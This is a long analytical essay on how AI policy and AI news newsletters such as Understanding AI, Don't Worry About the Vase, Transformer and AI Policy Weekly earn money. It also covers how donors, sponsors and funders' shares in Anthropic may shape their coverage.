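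The institute is no more neutral about AI than the Center for AI Safety. Its chair, president and chief government affairs officer all signed the statement against Anthropic. An author in Uuk's position can report every date correctly and still favour one side, by choosing whose analysis to summarise or by describing a delay as a threat to safety when businesses call it a relief. This risk comes with the format and does not show that Uuk favours a side.

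AI Policy Weekly, from the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, is an example of this kind of selection. In the 2025 farewell issue, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed AI laws that Congress had passed since the newsletter began in December 2023. He then listed eight bills that had not passed, and said he had chosen them from those the group had endorsed. Readers could check each entry, but they could not learn from the list which bills the group had opposed or ignored. Kraus also described the group's own model legislation and urged Congress to pass the bills "without delay". The publisher's aims therefore shaped its coverage of a factual subject, although a farewell issue is likely to be more opinionated than usual, since the newsletter normally covered the week's three biggest stories.

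### The end of AI Policy Weekly

The same issue announced that the Center for AI Policy was closing for the foreseeable future. Kraus gave lack of funding as the reason and said that the newsletter's future was also uncertain. On its website, the center says that it has run out of money and stopped most of its work, apart from a network for young advocates and free reviews of draft legislation with help from volunteer experts. It has kept its legal status and says that many of its staff would be delighted to return if new donors came forward.

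The closure came quickly. Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, had appealed for money on effective altruism's online forum, saying the group would have to shut down unless it raised more within 30 days. The group aimed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and he said "traditional donors" had not provided the funding to continue. He presumably meant the foundations and wealthy individuals who usually pay for AI safety work.

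The Center for AI Policy closed even though, unlike Asterisk and Tarbell, it did not depend on one main funder. It says that it relied mostly on medium-sized and large gifts from individuals, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also received early funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn. It refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. To protect its individual donors' privacy, it did not publish their names, so readers of its newsletter could not find out who most of them were.

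The group's legal form may have made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but whose donors generally get no tax deduction. A newsletter inside such a group has to raise money from people willing to pay for lobbying, and some donors who would support a factual weekly briefing may not want to do that.

Kraus, the newsletter's main author, did not suggest that it had failed. Keeping him on would have cost far less than keeping a lobbying group open, but the newsletter had no income of its own. Reletter's directory entry for *AI Policy Weekly* lists only free issues. Kraus hoped to keep writing similar analysis for the same readers in a personal capacity. About a month later, subscribers received one more post, announcing that the group had "paused operations" and recommending another newsletter, The Output.

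## How reader-funded AI newsletters earn their money

AI Policy Weekly ended when its publisher's donors stopped giving. A newsletter that charges its readers avoids that risk, but most people who sign up never pay, so it needs a very large free audience to support even a small staff.

### From free sign-up to paid subscription

Understanding AI and Don't Worry About the Vase both run on Substack, a company that hosts newsletters and collects payments for them. Readers sign up with an email address and receive posts free. The writer then tries to get some of them to pay, usually by putting part of the work behind a paywall. The share of subscribers who pay is called the paid conversion rate. A newsletter's yearly revenue is its number of subscribers multiplied by that rate and by the average yearly price. Substack keeps 10 percent, as Henry Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter, and card processors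 take a further small share.

Substack earns more when its writers do, so it has good reason to help them grow. Nearly half of the readers who answered Timothy B. Lee's March 2026 survey had found Understanding AI through a recommendation from Substack. Farrell also describes features that nudge writers to start charging and readers to pledge money in advance.

Lee launched Understanding AI in March 2023 with everything free. Later that year, he announced in *I just activated paid subscriptions and would love your support* that some posts would be for subscribers only, at $8 a month or $75 a year. By then 190 people had pledged to pay. At the annual price, they would have brought in $14,250 a year, far less than a salary. Lee promised only two or three posts a month because many took a lot of research. His most popular post, a free explanation of how large language models work, had taken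 more than two months, and it presumably won him readers who later paid.

*1,000 true fans* (Lee, 2024) told subscribers in November 2024 that they had made the newsletter "financially viable". Lee took the title from a 2008 essay by Kevin Kelly, who argued that the internet let creative people make a living without a publisher or studio. If Lee had 1,000 paying readers, matching the title, their $75 subscriptions would have brought in $75,000 before fees, enough for one reporter to live on.

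### What Understanding AI earns

In June 2026, a reader commenting on Lee's decision to sell advertising estimated his income at about $215,000 a year before fees, assuming that 1 percent of his 273,000 subscribers paid $79 a year. Readers can check each figure against Lee's reply in the comments on Understanding AI and his other posts.

The count of 273,000 subscribers in late June is about right, since Lee's pitch to advertisers in Understanding AI (2026) gives around 190,000 readers in March and more than 290,000 in August. The full annual price is $79, but Lee said that many subscribers had bought at a discount. He also said that fewer than 1 percent paid, but did not give the exact share. The revenue estimate is therefore too high, and Lee confirmed that his revenue was below $215,000.

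The table holds the reader's subscriber count constant and varies the conversion rate. The last column uses a hypothetical average price of $60 after discounts.

| Paid conversion rate | Paying subscribers | Yearly revenue at $79 | After Substack's 10% | After Substack's 10%, at an average of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 683 | $53,900 | $48,500 | $36,900 |
| 0.5% | 1,365 | $107,800 | $97,100 | $73,700 |
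| 0.75% | 2,048 | $161,800 | $145,600 | $110,600 |
| 1% | 2,730 | $215,700 | $194,100 | $147,400 |
| 2% | 5,460 | $431,300 | $388,200 | $294,800 |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point, or 273 people, is worth about $21,600 a year at full price. If half a percent of the 100,000 free readers who joined between March and August started paying $79, they would bring in $39,500 a year before fees, which is not enough to pay for another reporter. They may also be less willing to pay than earlier subscribers, since clicking on a recommendation takes less interest than looking for a newsletter about AI.

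Lee's revenue has to cover two salaries. He said that neither he nor Kai Williams made more than $100,000 a year from the newsletter, that both could earn significantly more elsewhere, and that the business needed more revenue to last. He had called the business viable in 2024, when it apparently had to cover only his own salary.

The reader who made the estimate suggested cutting the price to $20 to $25 a year. At $20, Lee would need about four times as many paying subscribers to earn what he earns now. That might happen if price is the main thing stopping people from paying. But many readers probably don't pay because the free posts are enough for them, and a discount would not change that.

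### Why Lee began selling advertising

Lee said he was trying advertisements because he needed the money. He agreed with some of his readers' criticisms of paywalls and would have loved to live on advertising alone, but doubted that it would bring in enough. Advertising has not yet replaced the paywall. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Williams, 2026), a November 2026 article for paying subscribers, had a free introduction.

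Advertising makes free readers more valuable. Until 2026, Lee earned nothing directly from readers who never paid. Now more than 99 percent of his subscribers see advertisements, and a jump in free sign-ups gives him a larger audience to sell to advertisers. In his pitch, he stresses that many of his readers choose or recommend technology for their employers. He therefore has a new reason to keep corporate technology managers reading, although anyone writing detailed articles about AI would probably want them anyway.

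Lee's rules exclude some of his most likely sponsors, because the companies with the most to spend on reaching people interested in AI are often the ones he covers. Under the advertising principles of Understanding AI, a sponsor cannot appear on a story about its own industry or lobbying interests. If Lee mentions a company that has sponsored the newsletter within the past year, he will disclose the sponsorship. He may let sponsors pay for coverage of a broad subject such as education, science or robotics, but they cannot suggest angles or read stories in advance, a restriction that resembles the editorial firewall between a foundation and a newsroom.

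The reader who had estimated Lee's income also pointed him to a Substack writer with three times as many subscribers, who keeps everything free and apparently earns his living from consulting. Lee had considered consulting but rejected it because he wanted to do journalism full-time and thought consulting would make it hard to stay independent of the companies he wrote about.

### Mowshowitz's subscribers and patrons

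Zvi Mowshowitz does consult, for $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum. He charges $500 an hour, with a one-hour minimum, for work on games and for non-commercial projects that he considers fun and clearly beneficial. Clients can also use the time to commission a post. He writes on Don't Worry About the Vase that he can generally finish one in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so a commissioned post might cost $3,000, or $1,500 at the lower rate. He refuses work that he thinks would do more harm than good. Lee promises to label all sponsored content, while Mowshowitz's terms include no rule about labelling commissioned posts, though he may well label them in practice.

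Mowshowitz's whole blog is free, so a paid subscription is closer to a gift than a purchase. He says that subscriptions motivate him, help him justify the time he spends writing, and give him a budget that could pay for assistance. They also raise his Substack ranking, so a subscription is worth more to him than the same amount given another way.

He has larger donors too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Mowshowitz (2025) listed his own blog among the options and said that "generous anonymous donors" let him write full-time, which "is what makes this blog possible." This confirms the blogger Jenn's account of his patrons. Mowshowitz described their support as essentially unconditional. He talks to them and values their opinions, but says that they never try to influence his decisions and that he feels no pressure to write to secure the next gift. He said the blog needed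 no more money, but that with a lot more he might hire help or even build a full news operation.

If large gifts make the blog possible, it belongs with the donor-funded publications, even though anyone can buy a subscription. Mowshowitz gives no sums, so the split between gifts and subscriptions is unknown.

Mowshowitz's arrangement gives him more freedom than most grants would. Asterisk has had to return to funders for new grants, and Mowshowitz argues in his guide that repeated applications distort people's work by forcing them to keep proving its worth. But his arrangement is also less open, because he knows who his donors are and his readers do not. The Tarbell Center, by contrast, refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. Readers of Transformer can look up Coefficient Giving and consider what it wants, but readers of Don't Worry About the Vase cannot tell whether a patron owns shares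 in a company that Mowshowitz reviews. Nothing suggests that any patron does, though readers have only Mowshowitz's word as assurance.

### Where donor money and reader money mix

Lee publishes a list of everyone who has paid him since 2008. The January 2026 version, *Disclosure Statement* (Lee, 2026), reported no outside donors or investors and said that the newsletter had supplied more than 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024. He had also earned a percentage of ticket sales from Ride AI, an April 2025 conference with corporate sponsors, though he did not sell the sponsorships himself.

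The list includes about $3,000 that Asterisk paid Lee in 2023 for an article on the state of technology journalism. Some of that money probably came from Open Philanthropy, Asterisk's main funder. The fee equalled 40 annual subscriptions at that year's price, which is too little to make Lee dependent on either organization.

The Tarbell Center's support for Williams was probably much more important. Lee's revenue fell short of $215,000. If Williams received Tarbell's top stipend of $70,000, it was worth about a third of that amount. Lee's statement about donors can still be accurate, because it covers his own income and Tarbell supported Williams. But subscribers who read only that statement would not have learned of Tarbell's support, which Williams disclosed in his biography.

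Mowshowitz also helps give away donors' money. He was a recommender, or grant evaluator, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and in the 2025 round he was on its Freedom Track, one of three groups of evaluators. The fund's support for Tarbell has included an offer to match up to $200,000 in donations to a Tarbell Center fundraiser.

This does not show that Mowshowitz steered money to Tarbell. He may well have ranked it below other organisations, because he wrote in his guide that he had given low priority in 2025 to developing talent, and he listed Tarbell among the organisations he considered "essentially talent funnels". He has a more general conflict of interest because he writes about AI policy while helping to decide which groups working on it receive money, though he disclosed in the guide personal ties to some of the groups he recommended, including a seat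 on the board of one.

He also uses the blog to raise money for his own nonprofit, Balsa Research. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 1 December, reprinted the group's appeal for $650,000. Balsa campaigns against the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports, and does not work on AI. Mowshowitz said in 2025 that he did not intend to take pay from Balsa unless it received much larger donations. Even so, the appeal resembles how the Center for AI Safety uses its newsletters to promote its other work.

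### Writing what people will pay for

Casey Newton writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies. In an interview that Farrell quotes, he said that for a media business to work now, "somebody has to want to pay you $10 a month or $100 a year". Newton was happy with how this worked for him but did not think it was ideal for technology journalism. Some important stories interest few people, and others would not persuade anyone to subscribe.

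Farrell thinks subscription income pulls most writers towards common topics, but allows an exception for those with deep knowledge that people will pay to read. Lee may be one of them. His readers told him in March that self-driving cars, robotics and semiconductors interested them least. He said he would not give those preferences too much weight, and he was already planning a series on robots.

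Readers had more influence over Mowshowitz's choice of subject. He told McKenzie in the podcast interview *Bet on it* that he had been writing weekly posts about Covid-19 and joked, as the pandemic wound down, that weekly posts about AI should replace them. His readers urged him to do it. He had worried about the dangers of AI since about 2007, so they were encouraging an interest he already had. Readers can also push a writer into bad habits, but his patrons' money should make that pressure easier for him to resist.

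A subscription newsletter often depends on one person's time. Before Understanding AI, Lee worked full-time for about a year and a half on another newsletter, Full Stack Economics. When he moved on, he put it on hold and suspended its paid subscriptions, according to the Full Stack Economics post *I started a newsletter about AI*. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that his blog took up every hour of every day, and by December 2026 he had not found time to update his guide to nonprofits. Transformer has several editors and could probably survive losing one. Hiring a second reporter makes a newsletter less dependent on one person, but it then has to earn a second salary, as Lee's now does.

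In April 2026, Newton described in Platformer how a fixed schedule strains reporting. He had received an excellent tip and felt something close to dread, because checking it would take many phone calls and perhaps meetings with sources, and he had columns to write. Over the years, he had filled most of his schedule with analysis of other people's news because he could produce it on time.

### Competition from AI summaries

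Newton changed Platformer in April partly because he increasingly doubted that analysis. In January, he had built an automated daily briefing that summarised links, and he judged it about as good as he was at finding interesting stories. He concluded that AI had already taken much of the value out of collecting links. Analysis might lose value next, particularly for the executives and policy staff who read Platformer, because an AI agent could write a briefing suited to their jobs and answer questions about it.

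Newton therefore stopped promising three columns a week and dropped the long list of links that followed each one. Free subscribers still get one column a week. Paying subscribers get a second on Thursdays, with news of what he is hearing and working on, and more stories when Platformer has something to report. He kept a section of short news items with commentary because readers liked it. He wanted more time for reporting, which AI could not easily replace. He called the change an experiment and said he found it "somewhat terrifying".

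Publishing fewer posts is a risk for a business that sells subscriptions, since some people pay for a regular supply. Newton's subscribers had told him they were paying for quality rather than quantity, but those who write in with encouragement are probably more loyal than average. Platformer also has some income from advertising. Its *Advertising policy* excludes any company that has been the subject of a column since 2020. That rule is easier to check than Lee's ban on companies he is likely to write about, because anyone can search the archive. An older version, *Advertising Policy*, listed more than 160,000 subscribers to the free edition. Every 1 percent of them who paid $100 a year would bring in $160,000 a year before fees.

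Other publishers share Newton's worry. In November 2026, *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming* (Werdmuller, 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that AI agents and inbox summaries threatened to cut how long people spend reading newsletters and how many links they click. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and the media, argued that publishers had turned to email because no algorithm stood between them and their readers. Email providers are now adding such an algorithm. Advertising may not offer much protection, since a sponsor gains little from a reader who sees only a summary.

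There is less evidence that AI has already cost newsletters much money. Newman (2026), in *It's getting harder to sell a newsletter*, cited the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had lost a third of her paying subscribers in several months and predicted that AI would kill off newsletters. Newman's own technology advice newsletter had about as many paying subscribers in October as at the start of the year, which he blamed on the economy and on fatigue with email and subscriptions. Neither writer runs a specialist AI newsletter, and Understanding AI gained free readers quickly in the same year. Interest in AI may be protecting Understanding AI from a wider decline, at least in sign-ups.

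AI is more of a threat to newsletters that charge for brevity. Willison (2025) keeps all his writing free, but offered sponsors who gave $10 a month a short monthly digest of his best work, under the slogan "pay me to send you less". AI can now produce a passable digest of a free blog. His sponsors may not mind if, like Mowshowitz's subscribers, they are paying mainly to support him.

Transformer loses no subscription revenue when someone reads an AI summary of it. Its main funder wants its reporting to reach people who make decisions about AI, and a summary might serve that purpose nearly as well as the original. But a reader who is content with a summary of Lee's work will probably never pay him.

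## How funders could shape coverage and what the safeguards stop

A funder as important as Coefficient Giving is to Transformer could influence coverage by telling editors what to print, or by funding only people who already share its views. Editors might go easy on it because they want the next grant, or not investigate it at all. The funder might also own shares in a company that the publication covers. Most written safeguards target direct orders, which are the easiest kind of influence to forbid and probably the rarest.

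### What the written rules cover

Transformer claims editorial independence from the Tarbell Center as well as from its funders. Companies cannot pay for coverage, and staff turn down gifts worth more than about $50. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, but they may own broad index funds.

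The rules are looser for freelancers, who may own such shares but must tell their editor about any conflict of interest. The editor then decides whether to tell readers. Transformer does not disclose friendships, which leaves many relationships undisclosed in a field where many people know each other.

In a one-sentence policy, Asterisk claims "full editorial independence" and promises to disclose its relationship with funders in any story that mentions them. The policy doesn't define independence, so readers can't tell whether a funder may see a draft.

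Timothy B. Lee has no donors, but he writes stories for Understanding AI and also deals with its sponsors, so he cannot separate the two jobs. Instead he relies on disclosure. His published list of income includes items as small as the $1,500 he earned driving for Lyft in one month of 2014, as well as a gift from his brother, who had sold a company to Google. Lee owns shares in Vox Media, in his brother's email company and in Ouster, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use. He won't cover any of the three while he holds the shares. This slightly limits his reporting on self-driving cars, because he has to leave out one of their suppliers.

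| | Transformer | Asterisk | Lee, for Understanding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' role in stories | None in choosing, reviewing or framing them | "Full editorial independence" | No donors; sponsors cannot suggest angles or read stories early |
| Disclosure | In stories that cover a funder or interview its staff | In stories that mention a funder | Public list of income; also in stories that mention a recent sponsor |
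| Advertising | None | No stated rule | Allowed, but not from companies he is likely to cover |
| Writers' own shares | Banned for staff in companies they cover | No stated rule | Listed, and he avoids covering those companies |
| Funders' shares in AI companies | No stated rule | No stated rule | Does not arise |

### Orders and selection

A firewall is a reasonable defence against orders from donors. If a donor asked for a change to an article, Transformer's staff would know that the request broke a published rule, and any of them could expose it. Public complaints about Tarbell have been about who its donors are and what they believe, rather than orders they gave.

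The same firewall doesn't stop donors from shaping coverage by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten writers apply for grants and half of them worry about catastrophic risk. A donor who shares that worry funds those five and never contacts them again. They write what they would have written anyway, but with more time and better editing, while the other five have to find other work. As a result, the public reads more about catastrophic risk.

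Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, openly selects journalists by subject. It pays freelancers to report on technology for six months. In its call for applications for 2025, it said it would prioritize "beats that intersect some of our key focus areas". When it announced its next group, it promised the reporters full editorial control (Omidyar Network, 2026). In the same announcement, one of its directors said the reporters would investigate who holds power over AI and whether those people use it responsibly. Both statements can be true because the firm had chosen reporters who already wanted to ask those questions.

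When funders shape coverage by choosing whom to support, it is unfair to call an individual reporter bought, since the grant may have changed nothing in her work. Their choices affect the field as a whole, and a publication can do little about that except tell readers where it stands. Transformer states its belief about AI, but also says that it does not know how likely such a transformation is and that it wants to publish a range of opinions. Readers can take a stated belief into account, but they can't tell what coverage is missing because nobody funded it.

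Subscribers select writers too. Lee has a job because enough people liked his work to pay for it. But each of them decided separately, and no single subscriber could have stopped the newsletter from existing.

### Renewal and the stories nobody writes

A funder can end a project without disliking any of its articles. Fortune (2016) reported that First Look Media, which Pierre Omidyar funded, had stopped funding Reported.ly, a social news service run by the former NPR journalist Andy Carvin, at a time of financial pressure across the industry. Editors who know this can happen may start guessing what would please the funder, and no rule against interference can prevent that.

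Some newsrooms define a firewall more broadly than Transformer does. Proof News, a nonprofit that Omidyar Network also supports, follows an industry standard that separates coverage decisions from "sources of all revenue". That would be difficult at Transformer, where Shakeel Hashim edits the stories and is also on Tarbell's leadership team. He presumably knows when a large grant is due for renewal, which would happen less often if grants were longer.

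Disclosure is also limited to stories that get written. If an editor decides not to investigate a donor, there is no article to put the disclosure in.

Transformer has published criticism of its main funder. Its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined what might happen if Anthropic's staff gave their new wealth to AI safety groups. It warned of groupthink, because many groups that monitor Anthropic employ people who share its staff's worldview. It quoted the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar on the risks of paying people to hold you accountable. It also reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, that Coefficient Giving would not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

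The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's primary funder and that Jeff Kaufman, whom it quoted, had donated to Tarbell. It also named Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, as a likely beneficiary of Anthropic money. Longview had given to Tarbell too, but Transformer did not disclose this until 12 March, after publication. The editors corrected the omission openly, but the omission shows how hard it is to keep track of everyone in a small circle of donors.

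Transformer's article treated Coefficient Giving fairly but was not especially tough on it. It credited Coefficient Giving for admitting that it supplied too much of the money in AI safety, and repeated Elmore's accusation without testing it. Testing it would have required looking at the financial ties between Coefficient Giving's main donor and Anthropic, which the article did not mention.

### Donors' shares in Anthropic

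Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had a large stake in Anthropic. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. This was public four months before Transformer's article.

Moving the shares into a nonprofit should stop the couple from keeping the profits, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But if Anthropic does well, the nonprofit has more to spend on causes they support. An organisation that depends on their grants could benefit too, even if it owns no shares.

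Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving with Moskovitz and Tuna, now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025) and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's article did mention this.

Jaan Tallinn, Tarbell's second-largest donor, was another early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a June 2026 news story, named him among the early investors who could gain from the IPO. That implies he still had shares in June, but it doesn't show how many.

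Omidyar Network's purchase is much better documented. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX, and said it hoped that investors who cared about Anthropic's mission would help protect the company's focus on safety. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million, or about $30 a share, while the Ford Foundation invested $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. None of them obtained special rights. Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive, said they were "under no illusions" about their influence, and all three said they would sell if Anthropic abandoned its values. ImpactAlpha disclosed in the article that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored some of its projects and that Ford had invested in ImpactAlpha.

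When Anthropic went public in November 2026, all these holdings gained a market price that changes throughout the day. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported that they fell to about $85 the next afternoon and put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. If the nonprofit vehicle kept Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, that stake is probably worth several times $500 million.

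Omidyar Network's stake may have grown even faster. Critics say it was worth more than $55 million at the opening price. That would require nearly 500,000 shares, ten times as many as the firm bought, which is plausible if Anthropic has since split each share into ten. Anthropic certainly has far more shares than it did in 2024. Its value at the first day's close implies about 13 billion shares. At $30 each, that many shares would have made the company worth $390 billion, but investors valued it at only $61.5 billion in March 2025. If the critics are right, the stake lost about $13 million between Thursday's opening and Friday afternoon.

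Transformer bars reporters who cover Anthropic from owning shares in it, but the rule doesn't cover funders' holdings. Its disclosure rule applies when Transformer covers a funder or interviews the funder's staff. A story about Anthropic alone meets neither condition, so Transformer could follow its policy without ever telling readers about its donors' stakes.

Refusing money from investors in AI would be drastic for Tarbell, because Coefficient Giving and Tallinn supply nearly all of its recorded funding. It would also rule out many ordinary endowments, because most broad share funds include Amazon and Google, which together owned about $316 billion of Anthropic after the flotation. A standing disclosure on Transformer's ethics page, with a short version in articles about Anthropic, would be much less drastic.

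It is also unclear what kind of coverage would benefit a donor with Anthropic shares. Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Such warnings might help Anthropic if customers and officials see it as the careful company, but they could also lead to laws that reduce its profits. The Center for AI Safety led November's public attack on Anthropic even though Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, sits on the Center's board. His investment may have given him a reason to stop the attack, but he either did not try or did not succeed.

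Commercial owners can have the same kind of conflict. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cited reporting that the Washington Post had published editorials and opinion columns in favour of building data centres, often without clearly disclosing its owner's interest. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which runs many data centres.

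Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, is himself the investor. As one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, he had shares worth about $20 billion the day after trading began, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that each founder had sold about $280 million more in the offering. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding. Clark tells readers where he works, so they can at least guess that Anthropic has made him very rich.

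### The complaint about Jasmine Sun

Omidyar Network's shares became part of a public dispute in November 2026. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley culture, had been one of nine journalists in Omidyar's residency programme that year. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, valued the residency at $50,000, made up of $8,000 a month and a $2,000 travel budget.

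*Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed the complaint from ZeroHedge, an unreliable American site. ZeroHedge said the New York Times hired Sun for its opinion section on 17 November. The next day, when Anthropic set its share price, the newspaper ran her article about what the company's employees believe. According to ZeroHedge, the article did not mention that she had received money from an Anthropic investor or from Tarbell.

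Omidyar Network's own pages confirm the residency and the purchase of shares. The claim that disclosure was missing comes from ZeroHedge, and 凤凰网 noted that there was no direct evidence that an investor had interfered with the article.

Sun had been open about the residency. On her newsletter's website, she thanks Omidyar Network's programme, the grant programme Emergent Ventures, (m)otherboard and her paying subscribers. She writes that she works "without any external editorial oversight", belongs to no camp in the argument over AI, and depends on individual subscribers to keep going. Omidyar Network said its residents had complete editorial autonomy. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said that Tarbell had not funded the New York Times article. It had paid for a story about data centres in August, and the story disclosed the grant.

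If Crosson is right, the complaint about Tarbell is weak. The complaint about Omidyar Network is stronger, because the firm had announced that Sun would use her residency to study the communities, values and subcultures behind the AI industry, which is close to the subject of the article. According to ZeroHedge, the article's title refers to a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees. The six-month residency would have covered about half of that year, so the stipend may have paid for some of the reporting.

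Sun's residency should have ended by July, and Omidyar Network owns a tiny fraction of Anthropic, so she had little obvious reason to favour the company on the network's behalf. Still, a sentence in the article about the residency and the shares would have let readers decide for themselves. Her website was a poor substitute, because few people look up a writer's past grants after reading a newspaper column. The passage that thanks her funders also doesn't mention that one of them owned part of Anthropic.

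The Guardian had faced a similar complaint in April. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar* (2026) objected that the newspaper had started an AI series in partnership with Omidyar Network, nearly two years after the firm announced its investment. The outlet is partisan and the article misdated the firm's founding by 20 years, but the partnership raises the same question about what a newspaper should tell its readers.

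### Tofel on OpenAI's gifts

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, thinks newsrooms should be slow to refuse donors. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (October 2026), he argued against vetting them for their politics or even for how savoury their business practices are, because readers may doubt that a newsroom can fairly cover the donors it bans, and may assume that it endorses the rest. He said he would have accepted a cheque from the Koch family's network, though ProPublica never received one. He also would not refuse corporate money in general, since almost every large donor's fortune comes from a successful company.

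Tofel was nevertheless worried about OpenAI, which he called the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. It had given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, largely through two journalism charities that he disclosed were occasional clients of his. He thought OpenAI almost certainly saw this spending as marketing, and that it might also soften journalists' support for regulating or taxing AI. The sums mattered far more to newsrooms than to OpenAI, which had spent about as much trying to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given out over several years through one of those charities. He also reminded newsrooms that they were fighting AI companies in court over the use of their articles, and that Facebook and Google had withdrawn support for journalism before.

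Tofel advised newsrooms to take the money knowing the risks, treat it as temporary, and spend a comparable amount on holding AI companies to account. He trusted editors to resist their funders but thought the temptation grew with the size of the gift, and he wanted journalists to point out colleagues' compromises when they saw them. That is one of the few safeguards that could catch an editor avoiding a story, because an outsider can notice the missing coverage.

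Other nonprofit newsrooms are stricter. The Examination refuses money from any source that its board thinks has a conflict of interest with its work. Tarbell takes no corporate contributions from companies that develop frontier AI and, for now, no personal donations from their employees, according to the policy that Transformer quoted. These rules exclude donors based on what the newsroom covers rather than on the donors' politics, so Tofel's main objection is weaker against them. Oddly, though, Tarbell turns away an Anthropic engineer with a few thousand dollars to give but accepts grants from major investors in the same company.

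Tofel was much less worried about gifts from people who had grown rich from AI, because he expected them to be numerous and to have different motives. Tarbell's donors don't yet fit that description, though Anthropic's flotation may eventually help. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, but Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out that the value of the company's giving depends on its share price.

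Some of this money could reach Transformer despite Tarbell's ban on employees' donations. Coefficient Giving now invites other wealthy people to contribute to its funds, including one for AI safety, and Longview also advises donors in that field. An Anthropic employee could give to either, and that organization could then make a grant to Tarbell. Tofel advised newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name both the company and the intermediary. Transformer could do the same with individual donors only if Coefficient Giving and Longview told Tarbell who the donors were.

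## Where the publications get their information

Rules about donors cover the money a publication receives, but the people it quotes also have funders, sometimes the same ones. How much this matters depends on how the publication gathers its information, which Transformer, Asterisk and Don't Worry About the Vase do quite differently.

### Interviews, essays and published documents

Transformer's reporters depend on sources. On 19 November 2025, Transformer published a draft of an executive order against state AI laws, about three weeks before Donald Trump signed one. In December, unnamed sources told it that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was proposing to replace the entire text of the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with language from California's SB 53. Both stories came out while there was still time to lobby against the plans.

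Shakeel Hashim described another kind of work to Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the 2024 presidential election. He had noticed that people in AI policy often had good arguments that nobody had written down in simple terms, and he wanted to publish them. His example was compute thresholds, which limit a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some of what Transformer publishes therefore starts as talk among specialists, and its content depends a lot on which specialists the staff talk to.

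Specialists often write Asterisk's articles themselves. They can explain their work without a reporter interpreting it, and they have room for detail that a news article would cut. But they also choose the evidence, and they are unlikely to ask their strongest critics for comment. The editors' biggest decision about sources is whom to commission. Asterisk presents its debate on AI and economic growth as typical of its range, and that debate avoids the problem by giving space to both sides.

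Zvi Mowshowitz mostly works from what other people have published. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its work from inside the company, including Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the announcement with a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 September to give such evaluators the same access as employees. He liked the choice of groups but concluded that the agreements fell short of the pledge, which the announcement did not mention. Readers could check this against the two statements, and he did not need an interview with OpenAI to write it.

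Two weeks earlier, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) had covered a closely related subject for Transformer. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Transformer at a conference called The Curve that they were working on a bill to have independent organisations audit AI companies. Jacobs said the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough auditors. The text of the bill was not yet public, so Mowshowitz's method could not have produced that story. However, reporters who meet sources at conferences hear most from the kind of people who attend them.

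### What sources can expect

| | Transformer | Don't Worry About the Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On the record | Usable unless the source asks for confidentiality |
| Going off the record afterwards | Only if the reporter chooses to allow it | Allowed, but he won't remove what he has already posted |
| Approving quotes | Not for on-the-record interviews | No stated rule |
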